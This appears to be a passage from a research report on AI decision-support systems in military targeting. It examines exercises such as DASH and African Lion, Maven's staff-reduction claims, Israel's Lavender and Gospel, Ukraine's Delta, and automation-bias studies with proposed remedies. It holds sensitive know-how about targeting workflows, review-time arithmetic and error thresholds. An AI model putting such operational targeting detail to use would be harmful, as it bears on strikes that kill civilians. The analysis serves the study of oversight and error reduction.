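If an analyst and the software label objects independently and each is right 90% of the time, they agree on only 82% of the objects. To agree on 95%, both would have to be right about 97% of the time. So if an exercise reports 95% agreement, either both are very accurate or their answers are not independent, for example because the analyst saw the software's label first.

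Rare targets make the number even less informative. In the earlier example of 20 missile launchers among 1,000 vehicles, software that never reports a launcher would agree with a perfect analyst on 98% of the vehicles. At 95% agreement, the software and the analyst would still disagree about 75 of 1,500 targets a day. Staff should probably spend most of their time on those 75, and it would be useful to know whether the software or the analyst was right about them.

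### African Lion: three minutes instead of hours

CBS News reported that a decision took three minutes instead of two or three hours in a drill in Morocco, part of the 2026 African Lion exercise. The staff used Maven in an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield. A human approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it.

The comparison is between one drill and an officer's estimate of performance five years earlier. Since then the Army has changed its radios, procedures and training as well as its software, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to Maven. A drill on a desert range may also leave out some of the slowest work, such as checking who lives near the target. If the older figure included those checks and the newer one did not, the two figures are for different tasks. Timing the same staff on the same problem with and without Maven would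 resolve most of these uncertainties, and the DASH organisers have shown that such a comparison can be done within two weeks.

Another officer at the exercise, First Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri, estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 soldiers in a practice assault on an obstacle. Breaching obstacles is one of the most dangerous jobs in an army, so using robots for it could save many lives. His estimate does not show whether the robots opened the way as quickly or reliably as 40 soldiers would have.

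### Project Convergence: planning in seconds

The Army tested a planning tool called COA-GPT (COA stands for "course of action") at Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experiment, at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The Army Research Laboratory has worked on the tool with Army planners for more than four years. Users can show what they want by drawing on a shared map, which should reduce misunderstandings because an arrow on a map is often clearer than a description in words.

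According to an Army release on DVIDS, the military's media service, the tool could compress planning from "days or hours to seconds". The release reports no measurements, so this is an aim. Planning as a whole probably cannot shrink that much, because the people who carry out a plan need time to read it, even if software can write it in seconds. Staff officers also plan partly to find out what they do not know, argue about the alternatives and make sure the units involved understand their parts.

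Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the same laboratory published an earlier test in *COA-GPT* (2024). They gave the planning program COA-GPT a mission in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II and found that it produced sound plans more quickly than programs that had learned by trial and error. The test compared only software, so it does not show how well a staff would work with the tool.

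The researchers at Fort Irwin intend to study which skills planners will need and how the tool changes the duties of a planning staff. If they publish the results, Project Convergence could provide better evidence on human-machine teams than the claims about speed do.

### What about allied forces?

American exercises now regularly include allies. Canadian battle managers took part in DASH 1, and Canadian and British operators took part in DASH 3, where they rotated through the same positions as the Americans. The public accounts do not give the allies' results separately. Separate results would help show whether a tool works outside the group that helped to design it, because officers from another air force learn different procedures and abbreviations.

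Ohlund mentioned that language models may not know military jargon and acronyms. The problem is worse in a coalition, because a tool that has learned one service's meaning of a word such as "engage" may misread an ally's message without anyone noticing. Testers could give the same task to an American, a British and a mixed crew and compare their decisions and misunderstandings.

### Wrong strikes and missed civilians

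The published results from DASH and the field exercises cover speed, the number of options and whether plans are workable, but not the number of strikes on the wrong object. DASH 2 required battle managers to weigh the risk to civilians when choosing a weapon, according to DefenseScoop, but the Air Force has not published how well they or the tools did so.

A simulation is a good place to count such errors because its designers know what every object is. They could put a school bus among the military lorries, or a family in a house beside the target. After each run, they would count the approved strikes that would have hit something harmless and the civilians whom neither the software nor the crew had detected. Comparing crews with and without the software would show whether it makes such errors more or less common. Software could well reduce them, for example by warning that a proposed bomb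 is too large for a target near houses.

Small exercises can easily miss rare errors. DASH 2 presented about 20 problems in an hour. Even if a crew made no wrong strikes in 20 independent problems, its true error rate could be almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no errors in *n* problems, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one strike in 1,000 goes wrong, a crew would need to complete about 3,000 problems without a mistake, which would take 150 hours of simulated battle at 20 problems an hour.

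Software alone can work through 3,000 problems in a day, while a crew would need weeks. This may help explain why results for machines are much more common than results for teams. It also limits what one can conclude from Ohlund's statement that his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. He did not say how many outputs his team examined, so readers cannot estimate how rare hallucinations are.

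### Outages and an enemy who deceives

The accounts of DASH do not mention a run in which the software failed halfway through. A crew that has let a tool combine the data for an hour may know less about the battle than one that did the work itself, and it would discover this just when it had to work without the tool. This effect would not be difficult to measure. Experimenters could switch off the tool without warning, question the operators as in Endsley's SAGAT method, and then time how long the crew takes to resume work by hand. They could compare the results with those of a crew that had never used the tool.

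The DASH 2 simulations lasted 45 minutes, which is too short to show whether a battle manager still reads every recommendation on the third night of an operation. The Army's headset trials, by contrast, sent soldiers on missions of up to 72 hours.

An enemy would also try to mislead the software. The FedOps solicitation quotes the Pentagon's definition of decision advantage, which is the ability "to consistently make better, timelier decisions than the adversary". Comparing a crew only with itself does not measure whether it has that advantage. The sprints use scenarios with a red side and a blue side, but the published results do not show how crews performed against human opponents who could change their methods. Ohlund said in September 2026 that the latest sprint had focused on game theory and that future ones would too, which suggests that the programme is moving towards testing this.

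A realistic test would give an opposing team a budget for decoys, false radio traffic and jamming, and let it watch how the crew reacts. After a few runs, the opponents might learn that the software always ranks a certain plywood launcher first. The testers could then count the missiles the crew wastes on decoys and the real launchers that escape in the meantime. They should repeat the test over several days, because the crew and the developers would also be learning, and adapting faster may matter more than starting with better software.

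## How do commands change when machines supply the targets?

Exercises such as DASH time a crew of a few people, but software that supplies targets changes the whole headquarters around that crew. Without it, intelligence staff collect reports from separate systems, compare them, plot the target and brief the commander. Pfaff writes that when software does most of this, the staff spend less time on these tasks and more time testing what the information means, deciding what matters and choosing how much risk to accept. He bases this partly on four years of observing the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose soldiers call the new way of working "fighting with data". He calls the old headquarters in his comparison an "intentional straw man" because today's staffs already use a good deal of software, so the change in a real headquarters is probably smaller than his comparison suggests.

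How a command uses the time it saves matters as much as the saving. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, put analysis at only 3% of staff time, so a hundred people did three people's worth of it. If software took over all the gathering, a commander could keep the hundred and get about 33 times as much analysis, or keep three and get the same amount as before. If the commander keeps three and expects them to handle many more targets, each target gets less thought than before, even though all three now spend all their time on analysis.

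### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure on staff numbers comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. The corps did so in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of its headquarters and now take place three times a year, according to the Department of War. Soldiers practise the whole sequence from finding a target to firing at it, first in simple simulations and eventually with live rounds. Developers work beside them and revise the software in 90-day cycles. The first test with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting.

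Probasco writes that the corps has matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq War, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had about 20 people, while the earlier one had the support of more than 2,000 staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit the comparison to an analysis by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and their own research centre at Georgetown University.

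The study is based on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise. Probasco considered the details of how soldiers use the system unsuitable for publication. She gives the two headcounts and reports that performance matched, but does not specify whether "performance" means the number of targets, the time per target or the share of correct decisions.

The two headcounts may also cover different kinds of staff. The 2003 figure includes people who supported the cell, some of whom may well have had other duties, while the later figure includes only the people in the cell. At least 21 companies, and possibly as many as 70, helped to build the software, and some of their engineers accompanied the corps on deployments. If each of the 21 companies had ten people working on it, the later total would be 230 and the ratio about 9 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. A fair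 comparison would count some of these workers but not all, because the same software can serve many units.

The cell of 2003 was also fighting a war, whereas the corps developed and tested its methods largely in exercises. Satellites, drones and networks improved a great deal in the 19 years between the two, so Maven does not account for the entire difference. The comparison also leaves out wrong targets and civilian deaths. A large reduction in staff is still plausible, because without Maven the corps had to collect data, match weapons to targets and obtain permission largely by hand.

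The claim has grown with repetition. Kahn and colleagues cite the study for a hundred-fold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco compares numbers of people and gives no times. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco turn the figure into a slogan, "20 do the work of 2,000", and expect improvements on that scale from proposed tools that do not yet exist, for supplying artillery ammunition and planning air missions.

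### What the remaining staff need to know

A small staff like the one in Pfaff's new headquarters needs people who can tell when the software is wrong. Defense One (2021) reported that the corps started a training programme, Project Ridgway, in 2021 because soldiers were not rushing to use the AI tools their leaders wanted. By the time of Probasco's interviews, some operators were switching off algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy. But those operators had learned the work when people still did much of it by hand, and an officer who has never had to identify vehicles in raw images may not notice such a drop.

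US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, went further during the 2026 war against Iran and put data scientists and engineers on its operations floor. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that one of their tools summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. Both figures come from one official interviewed by DefenseScoop. If they are right, the command saved a lot of labour, but it may also have lost the four or five people who had read the reports and could answer the commander's questions about them.

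Software also makes it easy to produce plausible plans, which someone then has to reject. Denzel (2026) argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* that the willingness to say no has replaced time as the scarcest resource in a headquarters. Rejecting the software's proposal is harder for a captain than approving it, because he has to justify a rejection to a colonel but can defend an approval by citing the software.

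### Easy targets crowd out important ones

Suppose software finds 200 foot soldiers and two senior commanders a day, and the force can strike 50 of them. If the staff take targets in the order they arrive, they will strike one commander about every two days. If they put commanders first, they will strike two a day and have 48 strikes left. Ranking the targets therefore quadruples the number of commanders struck, although the software finds the same people in both cases.

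The pressure is greater if important targets take more work. If an analyst needs 20 hours to confirm a commander's location and 20 minutes to confirm a foot soldier's, the analyst can locate either two commanders or 120 foot soldiers in a 40-hour week. A headquarters that reports its success as a number of targets will be tempted to pursue the foot soldiers.

Peter Layton argues in his RUSI commentary that this happened in Gaza, where foot soldiers were the easiest targets to find and soon dominated the lists at the expense of more important ones. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of its offensive, about 430 a day. The total is much higher than in its earlier operations there, but it covers targets of all kinds and does not show how many were junior fighters. Any army also has far more foot soldiers than commanders, so even a well-ordered list would contain more foot soldiers.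 To show that they crowded out senior commanders, a researcher would need to know how many commanders analysts could have found in the time they spent on other targets.

The same competition can affect what developers build. Wes Bryant, a former US Air Force controller who directed air strikes and later worked at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, said in Military Times' *Army debuts data operations center to serve as information hub* (2026) that most AI development had gone into finding enemy targets faster. He said little had gone into mapping where civilians live or updating the lists of places that forces must not strike.

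### Less time for each target

The average time available to review a target is the number of reviewers times the hours each works, divided by the number of targets. When targets arrive faster, each one therefore gets less review time unless the command adds reviewers or leaves some targets waiting.

Probasco reports that army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If the corps's 20-person cell made all of them and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per target, or 12 minutes if ten such cells shared the work. An obviously wrong detection takes a few seconds to dismiss, so the average matters less than whether the staff can spend an hour on a doubtful building.

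*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, but the rate doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. Ten reviewers working around the clock could have spent about 14 minutes on each. Staff may also have checked some targets long before the software ranked them, since armed forces prepare many targets before a war. The most specific public claims about review times come from Israel.

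### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used two systems that became widely known during the war in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender searches intelligence data for people who may belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army allowed wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred people by hand and finding the system right in about 90% of cases. They said the rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior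 militant.

If 10% of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking that a target is male would remove only the women among them.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

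Kahn and colleagues later wrote that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. But they make the point in a footnote and give no measured review times, so they do not settle what the officers did. Dwoskin also reported a debate among senior Israeli officers about whether the machines' recommendations had received enough scrutiny.

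If officers approved names in seconds because they trusted the software too much, they showed automation bias, as Layton argues, and better training might help. If their commanders had accepted a 10% error rate and wanted the list processed quickly, the officers were carrying out a policy, and well-trained officers would have approved much the same names. Both explanations could be true, since a commander who accepts a known error rate gives his staff little reason to look for errors.

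Whoever sets the threshold makes a decision about thousands of people at once. Suppose a system gives everyone a score from 0 to 1, and 1,000 people score above 0.9, of whom 50 do not belong on the list. If a general lowers the threshold to 0.7, he might add 2,000 people, of whom 500 do not belong there. This raises the error rate from 5% to about 18% without him looking at a single name, and each officer below him still sees only one case at a time. Israel has not published the thresholds for each period, the logged review times or the results of any later checks, which investigators would need to find out what happened in Gaza.

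### Do senior commanders take over?

A shared picture also lets a general see the same vehicle that a lieutenant sees. The general, 60 kilometres from the wood, can see the red symbol, choose the battery and order the strike himself. But he may be less likely than the platoon leader to know that a patrol has just set off in that direction.

*Tactical Generals* (P. W. Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who proudly told Singer that he had spent two hours watching video from a Predator drone, decided that a compound was a legitimate target and even chosen the size of the bomb. The story shows that a video feed can draw a senior officer into a junior officer's job, but it is a single account from before current AI and doesn't show how often this happens. There is even less evidence from headquarters that use systems such as Maven. Their logs should record who approved each strike, so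 comparing the approvers' ranks before and after the software arrived would largely show whether senior officers now make more of these decisions.

The opposite argument is that people who can see the whole situation do not need to ask permission. Under the US Army's mission command doctrine, commanders are expected to state their intent and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. A platoon leader who can see where the neighbouring units are and which battery has shells can act on that intent sooner than one who has to ask.

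General Stanley McChrystal shared intelligence widely within his special operations task force in Iraq and delegated decisions about raids. By his account, the force went from 18 raids a month in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006. This is strong evidence that a well-informed force can act much faster with delegated authority, but the number of raids does not measure how many hit the right house. His units were also highly selected and knew each other well, and they gained people and equipment over the same two years.

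Commanders have more reason to delegate when there are many targets. A general who spends five minutes on each target and works 16 hours a day can approve 192 of them, less than half of Israel's daily average in the first 35 days. If there are more, he has to delegate, shorten his review or let targets wait. Delegation also gives junior officers practice at deciding alone, which they will need if jamming cuts them off from headquarters.

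But a general who delegates every approval can still keep much of the control by deciding which scores count as a match, which targets rank first and what appears on subordinates' screens. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that advantage in war increasingly comes from controlling this "decision environment", though it offers no measurements. In the Lavender dispute, for example, if commanders set the error rate in advance, counting who approved each strike would make the system look far more decentralised than it was.

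### Delta and the way Ukraine fights

Ukraine's Delta is the clearest wartime example of a shared picture of the battlefield that reaches small units. Volunteers from the drone group Aerorozvidka developed it before the full-scale invasion, and the government approved it for use across the armed forces in February 2023. It runs in a web browser, so a soldier can open it on a laptop, tablet or phone.

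Units both add information to the map and use it. A drone crew that finds a Russian vehicle marks its position, and the same system can carry the crew's video. The map also includes information from ground observers, other sensors and satellite images, and civilians can report sightings through a government chatbot. A nearby artillery or strike-drone unit can then see the vehicle and attack it without waiting for a report to travel up one chain of command and down another. Kahn and colleagues list Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva as Ukrainian programs that combine battlefield data and provide recommendations.

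Layton argues in a RUSI commentary that such systems influence how a force fights as well as how fast. He distinguishes manoeuvre, which aims to surprise enemy commanders and break their will, from positional war, which aims to destroy soldiers and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them. Software can count soldiers and equipment, but surprise and will are hard to quantify. He therefore concludes that a force that relies on software will drift towards positional war, and that the front may stagnate if both sides do so. He suggests that Delta's spread in 2023 may have contributed to the stalemate in Ukraine that year, but calls this "conceivable, but unprovable".

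Layton infers the link between two established facts, the spread of Delta and the stalemate. Minefields, artillery, trenches and the drones themselves would have slowed both armies even without Delta. The stalemate could also have encouraged Delta's spread, because a static front makes a map of enemy positions more useful and easier to keep current. In August 2024, with Delta in wide use, Ukraine surprised Russia by advancing into its Kursk region. Layton also cites Ukraine's defence north of Kyiv against forces that outnumbered it 12 to 1, but that battle was in early 2022, before Delta, by his account, became widely used.

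A weaker version of his argument, that a force tends to pursue whatever its leaders count, has better support. Ukraine gives drone units points for hits they can prove on video, and the units exchange the points for equipment. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said in 2025 that raising the reward for killing a Russian infantryman from two points to six had doubled the number killed within a month. He was promoting the scheme, and the fighting may have changed that month for other reasons. If he is right, changing the reward changed what the units attacked. But people set the reward, so the case does not show that software itself favors certain targets.

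### Who is responsible for the symbol?

When one officer identifies a vehicle, chooses a weapon and gives the order, investigators know whom to ask about a mistake. In a command that uses software, several people each control one part of the decision. For a strike on a building near the wood, they might be the following:

| Who | What they control | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The agency that owns the building data | When it updates the record | That a targeting cell relies on the record |
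| The software companies | The classifier, the ranking and the display | Which rules the headquarters is working under |
| The senior commander | The error rate and the risk to civilians that the rules allow | Anything about this particular building |
| The analyst | Whether to confirm the detection | How old the building record is |
| The approver | The order to fire | How carefully the others did their part |

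The agency, the analyst and the approver can each do a reasonable job and still assume that another has checked what the building is used for. The agency may regard its record as background information, while the analyst treats it as confirmed. The approver sees that several people have worked on the target and may conclude that several have verified it.

Decisions are harder to reconstruct when many companies supply the software. Probasco found that a contractor, ECS Federal, brought companies into the Maven project and removed them as needs changed, and that several image-recognition suppliers sometimes worked on the same task. This competition probably improved the software, but after a wrong strike, an investigator has to find out whose model produced the detection and which version was running that day.

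US policy addresses weapons more fully than it does this chain. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to a person. The commander who orders a strike remains responsible for it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that doesn't establish who must answer for an outdated record or a badly chosen threshold.

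### Units that are not built for the data

A command that settles who is responsible for what may still be unable to use its data. Myers reported in November 2026 that many US Army units have this problem, although speakers from the Army and industry suggested that AI might help move intelligence faster between levels of command.

Part of the problem is access to data, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider a bigger obstacle than writing planning software. Much of the data the software would need, they say, exists only in individual units, often in slides or in spreadsheets that each unit designs for itself. The Department of War's *Army Launches Data Operations Center, Giving Warfighters Decisive Edge* also describes Army information as fragmented across old systems and separate organisations. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who is responsible for the Army's networks, calls this a data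 management problem rather than a shortage of data.

A unit also needs somebody whose job is to fix broken data connections. *Army Launches Data Operations Center Pilot Program* (Jamison, 2026) reports that delays in the Army's intelligence data platform disrupted targeting by soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division during an exercise. The Army had no help desk for such problems, so officers and data teams had to solve them on their own. This work takes time away from judging targets, and a comparison of 20 people with 2,000 leaves that time out.

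Staff structure is another obstacle. The U.S. Army article *Data Overload in an Age of Transformation*, about the 101st Airborne Division, argues that division staffs must change their procedures and organisation to cope with the amount of data reaching the operations floor. Military Strategy Magazine asks more broadly whether staff sections dating from Napoleon's time still suit a headquarters that uses generative AI. If intelligence, artillery and supply officers each keep their own data and report up their own chain, a common map will not make them work as one team.

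In April 2026 the Army opened a Data Operations Center, which officials call a "911 for data". Its staff find the authoritative source for a piece of information and connect it to the unit that needs it. The centre serves only divisions, corps and other large commands (Breaking Defense, *Army data operations center is open for requests*, 2026). The platoon leader at the wood therefore cannot call it about a missing map layer and depends on his division to notice the problem. The centre began as a six-month trial. The Army has extended it by 12 months to give its leaders more time to decide the centre's future (Harper, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*, 2026).

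## What reduces the errors, and how good is the evidence?

A help desk can reconnect a division to its data, but it cannot stop an officer from accepting a wrong label or relying on a building record that is ten years out of date. Proposed remedies for such errors would change the display, the training, the organisation of the headquarters or the rules. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, but mostly on doctors and members of the public and rarely on people who choose targets.

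*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven were about health care and five about national security. One of the 35, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, shows how harmful wrong advice can be. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
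|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to reduce errors of commission is to hide the software's advice at first. The fire-support officer watches the drone video without a label and records whether he sees a lorry or an armoured vehicle. The display then shows him the software's answer. If the two answers differ, he or a colleague looks again.

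In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI. Some had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. People relied less on wrong advice under all three arrangements than when the display showed the advice at once with an explanation or a measure of uncertainty. When the advice was right, they did about equally well with both kinds of display. They liked and trusted the more demanding displays less, so a force that chooses its software by asking users what they prefer may well reject the safer version.

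Other experiments in the review had mixed results. In a study of medical diagnosis by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall but more easily misled when it was wrong. Those who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer, and if the AI agreed with them, they could become too trusting of it later. The aircraft experiments cannot show whether judging first helps, because everyone in them answered before seeing the advice. Judging first does not fully prevent people from being misled, since the West Point cadets still followed some of the wrong advice.

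It also takes time. If an analyst needs 20 extra seconds per target, 1,500 targets a day require another 8 hours and 20 minutes, or roughly one more analyst on an eight-hour shift. A large headquarters can provide that, but analysts have to actually get the extra time. Shiye Cao and colleagues found that the AI influenced people more strongly when they had less time for their final decision, and that people relied more on their own judgement when they had longer to look beforehand.

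Errors of omission need a different remedy, because the officer cannot give a first opinion on a vehicle that nobody has pointed out. Romeo and Conti cite a study by Laura Matzen and colleagues in which users found it harder to notice a target the AI had missed than a false alarm. A headquarters could have analysts search a random sample of images with the software's markings switched off. If it receives 2,000 images a day, searching 5% of them for three minutes each would take five hours. This would give the commander a current estimate of how many vehicles the software misses, though it would not find every one.

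### Age, source and uncertainty

A display that shows when and how each item was observed can help soldiers recognize outdated symbols and records. The label might read "seen 14:02 by drone" or, for a building, "use last checked in 2013". The label takes a second or two to read and adds to the clutter on a small screen. The date must be that of the last observation, because the information in a ten-year-old record is still ten years old after a clerk copies it into a new database.

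There is little evidence that showing people the age of data reduces errors. In the closest experiment, Julia Wright's convoy study, adding the age of the information to the software's reasons made people's decisions worse, but they had to interpret the age themselves. For a moving vehicle, software could interpret it for them by drawing a circle that grows with every second since the last sighting. Experimenters could test the remedy by planting outdated records among current ones and counting how many of the outdated ones staff approve with and without dates.

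Showing the classifier's confidence is meant to stop people from treating a doubtful label like a certain one. This works only if the score is calibrated, so that about 80 of every 100 labels with a score of 0.8 are right. If snow or an unfamiliar vehicle reduces that to 60, people who rely on the score will trust the labels too much. In a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped participants match their trust to the AI's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. In Buçinca's experiment, displaying uncertainty did less to prevent overreliance than making people think first.

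Scores may be more useful for deciding what to check. If 200 of 1,500 targets fall below a chosen score and each gets an extra ten minutes, the checks add about 33 staff hours a day, compared with 250 if staff check every target this way. Errors among the high-scoring targets could then go unnoticed, so staff also need to check a random sample of those.

### Explanations

Explanations of an AI's advice are a weak protection against errors, though they are popular with developers and users. In a study of mammograms, heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI helped radiologists when it was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas. Complicated explanations added to mental workload in another study, and very simple ones made people especially vulnerable to bad advice in a third. Offering several types of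 explanation did not help people detect errors either.

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a strategy game and in mock radiology work. People who saw the explanations followed wrong advice no less often, and in some cases more often, but they finished sooner and were often more accurate. A command that measured only speed and average accuracy would count the explanations as a success and miss that people still followed wrong advice.

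Some kinds of explanation may still help. In the transparency experiments with unmanned vehicles and convoys, the software's reasons helped people who had information it lacked. Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt the user to verify the answer. For a suspected launcher, a display might name the feature that would distinguish it from a lorry and open the sharpest image of that part of the vehicle. This would take longer than reading a paragraph of reasons, because the analyst would have to look at the image.

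### Practice with a system that sometimes fails

Users who have never seen a system fail may not check it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. All of them learned that the aid could be wrong, but only half experienced wrong diagnoses during training. That half checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but still incompletely. The experiment had too few participants to give a reliable estimate of how many wrong decisions such training would prevent.

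When the failures occur also matters. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

That underestimation could cancel out the benefit. In the earlier example of an operator and software judging 1,000 vehicles, the operator accepted 90 useful corrections and 16 harmful ones, and ended with 874 right answers. If training halves the harmful corrections he accepts to 8 but also makes him reject 9 more of the useful ones, he ends with 873. There may still be fewer strikes on harmless vehicles if most of the harmful corrections wrongly identified such vehicles as targets. Trainers should therefore measure how often operators reject useful corrections as well as how often they accept harmful ones, and should have the software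 fail about as often in training as it would in real use.

Soldiers need more practice with an AI system after an update. Wen Duan and colleagues found that people transfer trust from one AI system to another, but seldom from one human colleague to another. A soldier who learned to trust Maven while it ran on Claude may extend that trust to a replacement model with different weaknesses.

### Knowing the job well enough to disagree

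General instruction in what AI can and cannot do is easier to organise than practice. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the president's June memorandum requires a curriculum for national security staff on AI's capabilities, limitations and uses. There is some evidence that telling people about errors changes their behaviour. In a simulated personnel-selection task, Cordula Kupfer and colleagues found that people who knew the AI might be wrong checked its recommendations more, and those who checked more made better decisions.

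Knowledge of the task may matter at least as much. Among 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds with an AI's help, those trained in wound care were less likely to accept its mistakes. The military equivalent would be to keep teaching analysts to recognise vehicles in raw images. This training takes weeks, and an army that cuts staff because the software is fast may lose the people who can teach the skill.

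Drills without the network prepare staff for jamming and preserve skills that the software otherwise replaces. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. A targeting staff could have similar difficulties if it lost its map. The study did not test whether drills prevent the decline, but a headquarters could find out by switching off the map for two hours each month and comparing the results over time.

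### A second source and an owner for every record

Independent verification addresses errors that people share because they all read the same feed. As the launcher example showed, checking against a second sensor can remove most false alerts but also miss more launchers. A second person at the same display is no substitute, since Skitka's two-person crews made as many automation errors as individuals did.

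Checking everything twice may be unnecessary. A Swedish trial that Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 randomly assigned some 80,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, two read only the scans the AI rated highest-risk, and one read the rest. This cut the reading workload by 44%, and the radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the ordinary group. This is some of the best evidence for any remedy here, because the trial was randomised and tested professionals doing their real work. But radiologists don't face an enemy who disguises military targets as schools, and hospitals later learn which patients had cancer. Armies would have to test such a division of work with decoys and deliberately misleading data.

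A second sensor does not correct an outdated building record if it sees the same roof as the first, so somebody has to keep the record current. If a command has 10,000 building records and each takes 15 minutes to check, an annual check of all of them takes 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Whoever maintains the records could check sites near likely targets more often, and an expired record could block a strike until somebody renewed it.

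This arrangement is plausible, but there appears to be no published trial of it in a targeting headquarters. Naming an owner is also unlikely to be enough unless that person has time to do the work. In Kupfer's experiment, emphasising people's responsibility did not make them check significantly more.

### A limit on targets per reviewer

A limit protects the time for all the other checks. At 12 minutes per target, a headquarters with 1,500 targets a day needs 38 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, compared with 16 at five minutes per target. With only 16, it can review 640 targets a day properly, and the other 860 have to wait.

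The argument for limiting how many targets an analyst reviews each day comes mainly from studies of time and workload. Thorough checking improved decisions in Kupfer's experiment, and an experiment with brain recordings linked higher workload to overreliance. Neither shows whether the limit should be 40 or 100. Some targets are also harder to review than others, so a fixed limit could encourage analysts to do the easy ones first. A minimum review time for each type of target may be better, with an exception for units under attack.

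### Testing people and software together

Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask what the human-machine team can do as a single system in a given setting. A test of this would use the intended staff, realistic time pressure and advice with known errors.

Such a test need not be very large. Suppose trainers believe that a new display will halve the share of wrong recommendations that analysts accept, from 18% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they need roughly 220 planted errors with each display. If every analyst reviews 200 targets, ten of them with wrong advice, 22 analysts per display are enough. At a minute per target, each analyst would finish in less than three and a half hours. The real number of analysts would be somewhat higher, because one analyst's answers resemble each other, but an army that holds exercises with thousands of soldiers could provide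 them.

The staff would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the model changed or they moved to a region with different vehicles and buildings.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on human control is the Department of Defense's 2023 directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Most weapons that select and attack targets on their own need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The first version, issued in 2012, listed "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes of unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

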